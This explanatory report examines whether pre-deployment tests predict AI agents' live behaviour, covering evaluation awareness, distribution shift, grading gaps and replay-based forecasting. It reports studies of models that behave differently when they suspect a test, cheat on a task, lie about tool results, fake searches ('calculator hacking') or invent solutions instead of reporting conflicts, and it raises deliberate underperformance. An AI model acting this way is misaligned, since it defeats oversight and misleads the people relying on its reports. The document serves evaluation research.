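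Researchers identified 5,000 neurons in the open model QwQ-32B that behaved differently while it was writing about being tested, and held them at their ordinary average values. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests, but refusals also fell in runs where it had never mentioned a test. The loss of the mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the drop in refusals. When the researchers held the same neurons fixed but preserved their effect along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back while mentions of tests stayed rare. About half of the drop therefore seems to come from the neurons' overlap with the refusal direction, and other steering experiments could overstate the effect of test awareness in the same way.

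### Evidence from clues and guesses

Researchers can also vary what the model reads, which needs no access to its internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, whereas Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a buyer could find that an agent's sensitivity to such a clue rises sharply from one version to the next.

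A clue that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In one researcher's follow-up post, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a prompt told models that safety researchers were about to review their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the open model qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning, so a tester who counted such mentions would have missed both changes. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a later version of their paper, Abdelnabi and Salem suggest one possible reason for fewer refusals: a model may comply more readily if it sees no real consequences.

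The best comparison with live work comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models respected warnings during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs but only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of live ones.

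The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs in which they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8 per cent of runs in which they guessed that the aim was to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads), presumably because they took the warning for an attack and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong objective raised or lowered it substantially. They caution that the test and live cases match only roughly.

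*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found the more familiar pattern, with three open models behaving more safely when they seemed to suspect a test. The benchmark gives a model a harmless-sounding instruction for a robot in a scene with a hidden danger, such as clearing a chopping board when the only free space for the knife is a child's toy box. The model either answers a single question about what the robot should do or controls the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 per cent of episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent when it didn't.

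This comparison doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because both varied with the version of the task. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19 per cent of single-answer episodes but only 6 per cent of step-by-step ones. DeepSeek was also much safer in single answers, with an unsafe rate of 2 per cent in the simplest chat version and 80 per cent in the robot simulator. There were twice as many single-answer episodes as step-by-step ones. If DeepSeek had shown suspicion at the 19 and 6 per cent rates, and had been unsafe in 20 per cent of single-answer episodes and 70 per cent of step-by-step ones regardless of suspicion, it would have been unsafe in 27 per cent of episodes with suspicion and 38 per cent without. The 20 and 70 per cent figures are guesses, but they reproduce most of the observed gap without any effect of suspicion.

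Alt found no systematic influence of test recognition on outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek was about to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid. It noted in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then guessed that it was probably meant to pour the bleach, and did so. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the agent's guess about the test's objective matters.

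Other work also suggests that the effects are small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test has little effect on what a model does, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a gap in compliance of more than one per cent in only five of 25 models. But Bharadwaj summarises work by the research company Goodfire and the UK institute which concluded that newer open models' saying that they are being tested inflates their measured safety.

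The disagreement is partly about what counts as awareness. An agent can mention in its reasoning that it may be in a test without behaving differently, and a clue in the prompt can change its behaviour a great deal without being mentioned, as happened with Opus 4.7. The evidence doesn't support a general correction, such as adding two points to every measured violation rate, because even the direction of the effect differs between models, so a buyer has to find out how its own agent responds.

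### Why more runs leave the bias in place

Suppose the invoice agent breaks a rule on 1 per cent of jobs when it suspects a test and on 5 per cent otherwise. It suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs and 5 per cent of live jobs. Testing will show a violation rate of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.4 per cent. In live work, the rate will be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.8 per cent. If the wholesaler processes 4,000 invoices a month, it will expect 56 violations based on the test results, but the agent will commit about 192.

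The 95 per cent interval is about 1.0 to 1.8 per cent with 3,000 independent runs and narrows to 1.36 to 1.44 per cent with 300,000. Both intervals are far below 4.8 per cent because every extra run has the same 90 per cent chance of arousing the agent's suspicion.

In general,

measured rate − live rate = (s_test − s_live) × (v_suspecting − v_unsuspecting),

where s is the share of jobs on which the agent suspects a test and v is its violation rate with or without suspicion. Here that is 0.85 × (−4) = −3.4 percentage points. The bias disappears if the agent is equally suspicious of test and live jobs, or if suspicion makes no difference to its conduct.

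| Case | Suspects test runs | Suspects live jobs | Violations when suspecting / otherwise | Measured | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 1% / 5% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Weaker recognition of tests | 54% | 5% | 1% / 5% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Live jobs look equally suspicious | 90% | 90% | 1% / 5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Suspicion makes conduct worse | 90% | 5% | 5% / 1% | 4.6% | 1.2% |

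The second row corresponds roughly to the best AUROC in EvalDetectBench. If a model's ratings of test and live transcripts follow normal curves with equal spread, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 can recognise 54 per cent of tests while mistaking 5 per cent of live jobs for tests. Recognising 90 per cent of tests, as in the example, would require an AUROC of about 0.98. In the last row, which resembles OpenAI's result, the buyer's mistake would be to reject a good agent.

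If the wholesaler knew in which runs the agent suspected a test, it could reweight the runs to match live work, as it did with the changed bank accounts. It can't do this if the agent sometimes suspects a test without saying so. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 900 of 1,000 runs but mentions it in only half of those. Of the 550 runs with no mention, the agent was suspicious in 450 and unsuspecting in 100. The violation rate across these 550 runs is 1.7 per cent, and the wholesaler would take this for the agent's violation rate when it suspects nothing, which is actually 5 per cent.

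### Which tests are most exposed, and what a buyer can check

Recognising a test is more likely to distort an agent's results on conduct than its results on skill. An agent that suspects a test may follow approval rules more closely, but it won't get better at reading a smudged total. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that models are also more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. The wholesaler can therefore be fairly confident in its score for matching amounts, but it should be more cautious about its results for forged invoices, requests to skip an approval, and files the agent shouldn't open. Skill results can still be distorted, since a model that recognises a test may look for the answer key, and in principle a model could deliberately underperform if it inferred that a high score would count against it.

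The wholesaler can begin by testing whether its own trials look artificial. It can collect records of the agent's test runs and of its work on live invoices, the latter perhaps from a pilot in which a clerk still approves every payment. After removing anything that labels the source, it can show the records to the model behind the agent, or a close relative, and ask in several wordings which are tests. With 50 records of each kind, a model that was guessing would score an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 per cent of checks. With 200 of each, the range narrows to about 0.44 to 0.56. A score near 0.5 is reassuring, but a high score shows only that the model can tell tests from live work, and doesn't show whether it behaves differently as a result.

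Adding a line such as "this is a test" and comparing the results is easy, but it can mislead. If the agent already suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs, the line can raise that share only to 100 per cent. In the example above, violations would fall from seven to five in 500 runs (1.4 to 1 per cent), and the wholesaler would wrongly conclude that suspicion hardly matters.

The wholesaler would learn more by removing clues that the task is a test. It can replace invented suppliers with plausible ones, fill the mailbox with ordinary correspondence, and make the dummy bank's replies match the real bank's format. It can also put one or two harmless tasks before the suspicious invoice, as Alt did after finding that models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately. Replaying past jobs, if the wholesaler has them, also tends to lower suspicion. If such changes cut the share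 of suspected runs from 90 to 30 per cent, violations in the example would rise from seven to 19 in 500 runs, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The 500 extra runs cost $250, and the changes take time to make.

Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest another comparison. The wholesaler could run the same forged invoices with two prompts, one stating the test's true purpose, such as checking that the agent stops when bank details change, and the other stating a false one, such as measuring speed. If the violation rate differs a lot between the two, the agent's behaviour in the ordinary test may depend on what it guesses the test is for.

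Usually only the developer can run probes or steer the model, so the buyer should ask the vendor how often the model suspects a test in work like the buyer's, and how much its violation rate changes when researchers suppress that suspicion. The answers soon go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

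## Whether the test tasks resemble the live work

An agent that treats every test invoice as real can still do worse in live work if the live invoices differ from the test ones. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. In the wholesaler's example, it lowered the agent's score from 96 to 92 per cent, the largest single drop between its test and live scores.

### How live work can differ

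The test may contain a different mix of jobs from the live work. If the wholesaler built the test from past mistakes, as Anthropic recommends, it will contain a larger share of difficult invoices than an ordinary month does. If the wholesaler took a batch from a quiet week, the test may contain too few difficult invoices.

Some kinds of job may be missing from the test. A new supplier might invoice in euros, or the purchasing department might start forwarding expense claims because the agent is good at invoices. Users of coding agents also give them new kinds of work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) collected 44 descriptions of work that people had done in the past month only because they had an agent, and 36 per cent involved an unfamiliar codebase, language or area. People are less able to spot an agent's mistakes in work they don't know.

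The live tools and data may be messier than those in the test. The live supplier list might have three entries for a company that appears once in the test copy, and the real bank's software sometimes times out.

How well an agent deals with customers or suppliers also depends on how they reply. Testers often have a language model play the other person, as τ-bench does. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. *UserProxyBench* (2026) adds that a simulated user may leak information, invent facts or stop early, in which case the agent is no longer doing the task the tester designed.

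Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do the retail tasks. They found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points. The wholesaler faces this problem whenever its agent emails a supplier a question, and the supplier may use its own agent to answer.

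Live jobs can also be longer than test jobs, and success tends to fall with length. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68 per cent of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The figure is approximate because an automated system estimated the hours, but a test made up of short jobs in January would have missed much of this growth.

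Work changes over time even when the users and their goals stay the same. Suppliers redesign their invoices, tax rates change, and the end of the financial year brings disputes that a test built in June won't contain.

### Reweighting the score

The wholesaler can correct for a different mix if it has tested each category of job separately. It multiplies each category's share of live work by the agent's tested success rate in that category, then adds the results:

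live success = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ,

where sᵢ is the live share of category i, pᵢ is the tested success rate, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the agent handled 98 per cent of routine invoices correctly in the test and 70 per cent of complex ones, such as those that cover several orders. If 70 per cent of live invoices are routine, its expected accuracy is 0.70 × 98 + 0.30 × 70 = 89.6 per cent. If only 40 per cent are routine, it is 0.40 × 98 + 0.60 × 70 = 81.2 per cent. In a month of 4,000 invoices, the agent would make 416 mistakes with the easier mix and 752 with the harder one. A test with equal numbers of each kind would have shown 84 per cent, which is too low for the easier mix and too high for the harder one.

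Published results contain larger differences. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B each succeeded on 64.32 per cent of tasks. But GPT-4.1 Nano succeeded on 81.05 per cent of retail tasks and only 32 per cent of customer support tasks, while Nemotron's results were more even. A company with nine retail jobs for every support job could expect GPT-4.1 Nano to succeed on about 76 per cent of them, or about 37 per cent if the proportions were reversed.

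Reweighting can also make an estimate less precise. If the wholesaler tested 450 routine invoices and 50 complex ones, the standard error for the complex ones is about 6.5 percentage points, counting each invoice as a single pass or failure. When complex invoices make up 60 per cent of live work, they account for most of the uncertainty in the reweighted estimate, and the 95 per cent interval around 81.2 runs from about 74 to 89. The wholesaler should therefore write more tests for categories that are common in live work and on which the agent is unreliable.

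### What reweighting cannot repair

The formula has no success rate to use for a category that nobody tested. Suppose 10 per cent of live invoices are in foreign currencies, the test included none of these, and the other 90 per cent of live invoices have the 70/30 mix. The agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 80.6 per cent (0.90 × 89.6), if it fails on every foreign-currency invoice, to 90.6 per cent, if it gets them all right.

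Reweighting also assumes that the agent does equally well on test and live jobs within a category. The complex invoices in the test may have been clean PDF files, while many of the live ones are photographs. If the agent's success rate on complex invoices falls from 70 to 50 per cent, its overall success rate with the 70/30 mix is 83.6 per cent instead of 89.6. The wholesaler could make photographed invoices a separate category, but it would have to know that the distinction matters and run tests for that category too.

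The shares of routine and difficult tasks may depend on the agent. Li (2026) illustrates this in *When Both Sides Adapt* with an invented example about drafting emails. Two models each write a usable email for 90 per cent of routine requests, but the weaker model succeeds on 30 per cent of difficult requests and the better one on 70 per cent. The better model's routine emails are also more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it something harder next. Eight in nine of its returning users bring a difficult request, compared with one in nine of the weaker model's. The better model's average success rate over the two rounds is then 81.1 per cent, against 86.7 per cent for the weaker one, even though the better model does at least as well on both kinds of request.

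A company that compared the two models by their overall live success would choose the wrong one. Li shows that a live comparison will agree with a comparison on identical requests if the difference on identical requests is large enough relative to the change in the mix and the variation in the new model's performance across requests. The same effect can raise an agent's success rate when its work is no better, for example if clerks learn to keep awkward invoices away from it. The wholesaler should therefore look at success within each category before concluding that an agent has improved or got worse.

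### Tests built from companies' own needs

To make the *AlphaEval* tasks more like live work, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with jobs that businesses need done. They spent about a month with each of seven companies and turned the companies' requirements into 94 tasks in six fields. They kept the vagueness of the original requests and agreed on the scoring rules with people who did the work. In one task, the agent must choose six of 24 job applicants, and the grader compares its choices with the company's real decisions about whom to interview.

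Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100. That total is the unweighted average of its scores in the six fields, which ranged from 35.91 in human resources to 83.35 in procurement. Because of this averaging, and because many tasks give partial credit, the total isn't a success rate. Lu and colleagues advise companies to weight the fields by their own work, which amounts to using the reweighting formula.

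When a test gives partial credit, an agent can score well even if much of its work is unusable. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, the best agent had a mean score of 89.2 per cent but completed only 28 of 36 attempts (77.8 per cent) perfectly. *EverydayBench* (2026) applies a strict pass mark to 77 everyday tasks on live websites. Claude Code passed only 54.55 per cent of them, even with the newer Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

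Lu and colleagues take the score of 64.41 as evidence of a substantial gap between research benchmarks and production. The score alone doesn't establish that, because it could also reflect hard tasks or graders with unusual preferences. Interview decisions depend partly on taste, so even an experienced recruiter from another company might score poorly on the applicant task. Measuring the gap would require the same agents' scores on ordinary benchmarks of the same kinds of work.

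Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, so bias towards its own work may have raised its scores. On 1,000 judgements, its grades matched a strict human expert's 85 per cent of the time and a lenient one's 89.7 per cent, while the two experts matched each other 84.7 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 also did very well in procurement, where programs did most of the grading, so bias can't explain its whole lead.

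The published margin of error is too small. The team ran the best combination three times and gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.83 points on either side, but 1.83 is the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual formula for three runs gives about 4.5 points, without counting uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The 2.6-point lead over the same model in Cursor, another agent product, may be luck. Codex's score of 53.45 with the same model is harder to explain by chance, so the scaffold probably made a real difference.

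An agent's failures may be more useful to a buyer than its total score. When a procurement problem had no solution that met all the requirements, agents usually invented a "best effort" one instead of reporting the conflict. The wholesaler's tests include invoices without a purchase order, which would show whether its agent does the same. Several companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved, so a pass mark agreed in January may be too low by June.

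### Automatic grading and maintainers' decisions

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements of the same work. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects and passed the projects' own automated tests in 38 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed had faults such as missing tests or poor documentation, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each solution.

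Four solutions is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing solutions were ready to merge, all four would be unready about once in 16 tries. The reviewers also were not the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) dealt with several of these problems in a larger study. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models to 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a model with 34 per cent approval would get 50. The adjusted rates were still about 24 points lower on average than the automatic grader's scores.

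Some features of the study probably exaggerate the gap. The maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human solutions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises their work after comments. METR does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code. None of the models tested was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

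The study also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every solution that failed the automatic tests, although OpenAI has found that such tests can reject valid work. METR checked 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution in only one task. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the result.

Agents can be useful even when many of their first attempts are unacceptable. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that those who adopted coding agents merged about 24 per cent more changes than they otherwise would have. But these engineers weren't delegating the work, because they could correct the agent's output before submitting it.

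Both METR studies kept the tasks and the agents' solutions the same and changed only the judge, so the gap they found comes from grading. An invoice grader that checks only the amount and the account would have the same weakness if the wholesaler's accountants also need the right cost centre and a note explaining any discrepancy. Differences between the test jobs and the live ones could widen the gap further.

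### An agent with real customers

The clearest field evidence comes from a randomised experiment on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. Alibaba assigned 302 workers to supervise an agent that handled standardised requests, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8 per cent of the chats were of a kind Alibaba considered suitable for the agent.

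The agent completed 35 per cent of its 11,069 chats without a human supervisor taking over. In 44.1 per cent, monitoring software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities and passed the chat to the supervisor. The supervisor took over another 8.6 per cent because the software detected frustration or doubt, and 12.3 per cent on his or her own initiative. The agent might have completed some of these chats if the supervisor had waited, so the 65 per cent takeover rate isn't a failure rate.

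The average duration of suitable chats fell by 16.8 per cent, and customers were no more or less likely to come back with the same problem within a week. But their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Even when the agent finished a chat alone, customers rated it 0.858 points lower than they rated workers in similar chats, although they came back no more often. A test that counted only solved problems would not have measured this dissatisfaction.

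Wang and colleagues' study shows that an agent can need help with most of its chats even after a company has restricted it to standardised ones. The study can't show how wrong a test score would have been, because it compared the agent with human workers and not with the agent's own earlier test results. Only about 17 per cent of customers left a rating, and the agent is more than two years old.

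### Representative samples and deliberate variation

Defenders of testing can reply that much of this gap is avoidable. If the wholesaler draws its test invoices at random from recent live work, it should get roughly the right mix, including the photographs and the awkward suppliers. It can then vary the wording, tools and faults to cover conditions the sample missed.

Some evidence supports the first half of this reply. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) used a fixed set of tests to predict whether changes to AI assistants would increase users' engagement, and froze the predictions before the live experiments began. The predictions had an F1 score, which penalises both missed effects and false alarms, of 82.9 per cent, and of 81.1 per cent in a separate group of experiments. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's overall scores for proposed business strategies correlated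 at 0.668 with the strategies' results in live experiments.

Both results are about telling better options from worse ones, which is easier than predicting a failure rate. If one agent scores 98 per cent in a test and 90 in live work, and another scores 95 and 87, the test ranks them correctly but its scores are eight points too high for both. Neither study measured whether an agent completed its jobs correctly.

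A random sample will also contain few uncommon jobs, such as those involving the changed bank accounts, and it may miss some kinds. If one invoice in 200 is of a certain kind, about one in twelve samples of 500 invoices will contain none of that kind. The sample comes from past work, so it can't include invoices from a supplier who arrives next month.

Deliberately varying the test tasks can fill some of these gaps, and it is getting cheaper. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) describes an automated process that writes and grades tasks on a company's own tool servers, so the test can use the same tools as live work. In its general study of 24 models, the share of tasks a model completed in all three attempts ranged from 7 to 51 per cent. But variation covers only what the tester thinks to change. Rabanser and colleagues found that an agent that copes with faults may still have trouble with rewording.

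The results of such variations also don't show how often the conditions occur in live work. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) found defects in 41.79 per cent of 10,000 turns of conversation that contained deliberate traps, and warns against treating this as an expected failure rate in production. The wholesaler would need to combine such a figure with live frequencies. If the bank's software times out on one live invoice in 200, and the agent fails in 40 per cent of runs with a timeout, timeouts cause a failure in 0.2 per cent of invoices.

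The reply is therefore strongest for comparing two agents and for ordinary jobs that resemble recent ones. It is weaker for rare jobs, new jobs, and jobs where other people's reactions matter.

### Checking coverage before delegating

The wholesaler can start by listing the kinds of invoice it receives. It should group them by how the agent is likely to handle them, which may not be how the accounts department files them. A photographed invoice and a PDF may belong to the same expense account but be very different to read. Clerks can suggest categories, and the pilot runs will reveal others.

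Next, a clerk sorts 400 randomly chosen recent invoices into categories, which takes about seven hours at a minute each. The resulting shares are only estimates, so if 12 of the 400 are in a foreign currency, the true share is probably between 1.7 and 5.2 per cent. By the rule of three, a kind of invoice that doesn't appear in the sample could still make up 0.75 per cent of live work, or 30 invoices a month, so the list needs a category for everything else.

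The wholesaler then records how many tests it has for each category. Its list might look like this:

| Category | Invoices a month | Live share | Test tasks | Tested success | Open to delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, PDF | 2,600 | 65% | 300 | 98% | Yes |
| Complex, PDF | 1,000 | 25% | 200 | 70% | Yes |
| Photographed or scanned | 240 | 6% | 0 | Unknown | No |
| Foreign currency | 120 | 3% | 0 | Unknown | No |
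| Everything else | 40 | 1% | 0 | Unknown | No |

The agent should succeed on 90.2 per cent of the 3,600 invoices in the tested categories if the test and live invoices within each category are alike. For all 4,000, the wholesaler knows only that the rate is between 81.2 and 91.2 per cent. A tested category may still be unsafe to delegate, since 300 mistakes a month on complex invoices could be too many.

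The 400 invoices in the untested categories go to a clerk. A simple program should sort the invoices by file type, currency and supplier's name before the agent sees them, and send any it doesn't recognise to the clerk as well. Alibaba similarly sorted its chats and left the unsuitable ones to its workers. The wholesaler needs to test the sorting program too, because if it labels a foreign-currency invoice as routine, the invoice will reach an agent that nobody has tested on such invoices.

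The wholesaler can delegate a category of work to the agent once that category has its own tests and the results are good enough. Testing the agent on fifty foreign-currency invoices, seven times each, would cost $875 at the earlier prices. The wholesaler should also repeat the clerk's count every few months, and whenever staff want to give the agent a new kind of work. If the purchasing department starts forwarding expense claims, a clerk should handle them until they have their own tests.

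## Using past jobs as test cases

A tester can replay old jobs as they arrived, with their vague instructions and half-finished correspondence, instead of writing tests that imitate live work. OpenAI replays past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI and tested only OpenAI's models.

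### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a developer has deployed model Y and wants to know how model X would behave in its place. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. Model X then writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the live product as possible. The simulation stops after one reply because continuing for several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

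Next, a program searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't already tracking. The developer adds any important ones to its list and, for each kind on the list, freezes the prompt that tells a grading model what to look for. The forecast is the share of X's replies that the grading model flags. If the developer releases X, it uses the same grading model and prompts on X's real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

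The comparison works only if the procedure stays the same. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about what a tool returned. They left out business accounts, coding work and conversations with attached files, so their main results don't cover jobs like reading an invoice.

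OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts across three model releases, leaving out GPT-5 because it had no predecessor in the data. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The researchers first asked whether each behaviour would become more or less common, and compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine of the 20 behaviours. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in seven (54 per cent).

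That difference comes from only five cases. Three were about extremism, where every model scored perfectly on the challenging prompts, so the prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts were right nine times.

A developer could also assume that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine. Developers can't use this pattern to decide when to trust the simulation, because they don't know beforehand which rates will change.

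The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

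The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been a much better guess.

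Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search for unlisted misbehaviour would have found it before release. However, Williams and colleagues showed this after the release, and for only one fairly common behaviour.

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then replaced them in April after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. When they did look, they found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation had seemed slightly better overall than assuming no change, though the difference was not statistically significant. Correcting the figure removed that lead.

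### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the live product, or because the sampled openings differ from what users bring to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and had it replay openings from its own conversations. The model and the source of the openings now matched live use, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated conditions. They then measured the effect of the openings by comparing this replay with the original one, which used openings from GPT-5.2's conversations.

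The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. The two kinds of error can cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

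Openings from old conversations can still mislead. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the product's instructions during those months, so users may not be the only cause of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations.

If the wholesaler already uses an agent, it can check its own replays in the same way. Suppose the current agent made mistakes on 24 of 400 live invoices, but on only 12 of 400 others replayed from the same month. The replay seems to miss half the mistakes, so a new agent that fails on 2 per cent of replayed invoices might fail on about 4 per cent of live ones. This correction is rough because, with so few mistakes, the true error rate on live invoices could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 times the rate on replayed ones.

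If the wholesaler only wants to know whether the new agent is better than the old one, it can replay the same invoices with both. Faults in the simulation that affect both agents equally will then largely cancel out. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 this way.

### Whether replayed jobs look like tests

Replayed conversations contain far fewer clues that they are tests than traditional tests do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own runs and judge whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. OpenAI reports that the figure for simulated conversations was 5.1 per cent. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

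The researchers also found that GPT-5.2's reasoning included remarks about how its work would be graded or monitored in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, compared with 62 to 76 per cent of runs in two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

These results come from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations it had begun itself, but a new model has to continue another model's work. The EvalDetectBench study found that regenerated transcripts can keep traces of the original writer. Even in a replayed mailbox, an invented forgery may look like a test, so a real fraud attempt from the wholesaler's own files would be better.

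### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's job is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files, databases and outside services that may have changed since. Letting an untested agent act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the coding agent Codex, then had GPT-5.5 continue jobs that GPT-5.4 had handled.

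They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the record of the original job, so that it could return the same result, or the same error, when the new agent made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other jobs;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

In a test of realism, a model based on GPT-5.4 compared the real and simulated versions of a job's last stage and picked the one it judged to be real. It picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would select the simulated version 50 per cent of the time.

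A high figure could also mean that the judge was poor at the task, although the researchers tried to improve both the judge and the simulator. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, OpenAI found that the simulated version won 42 per cent of the time.

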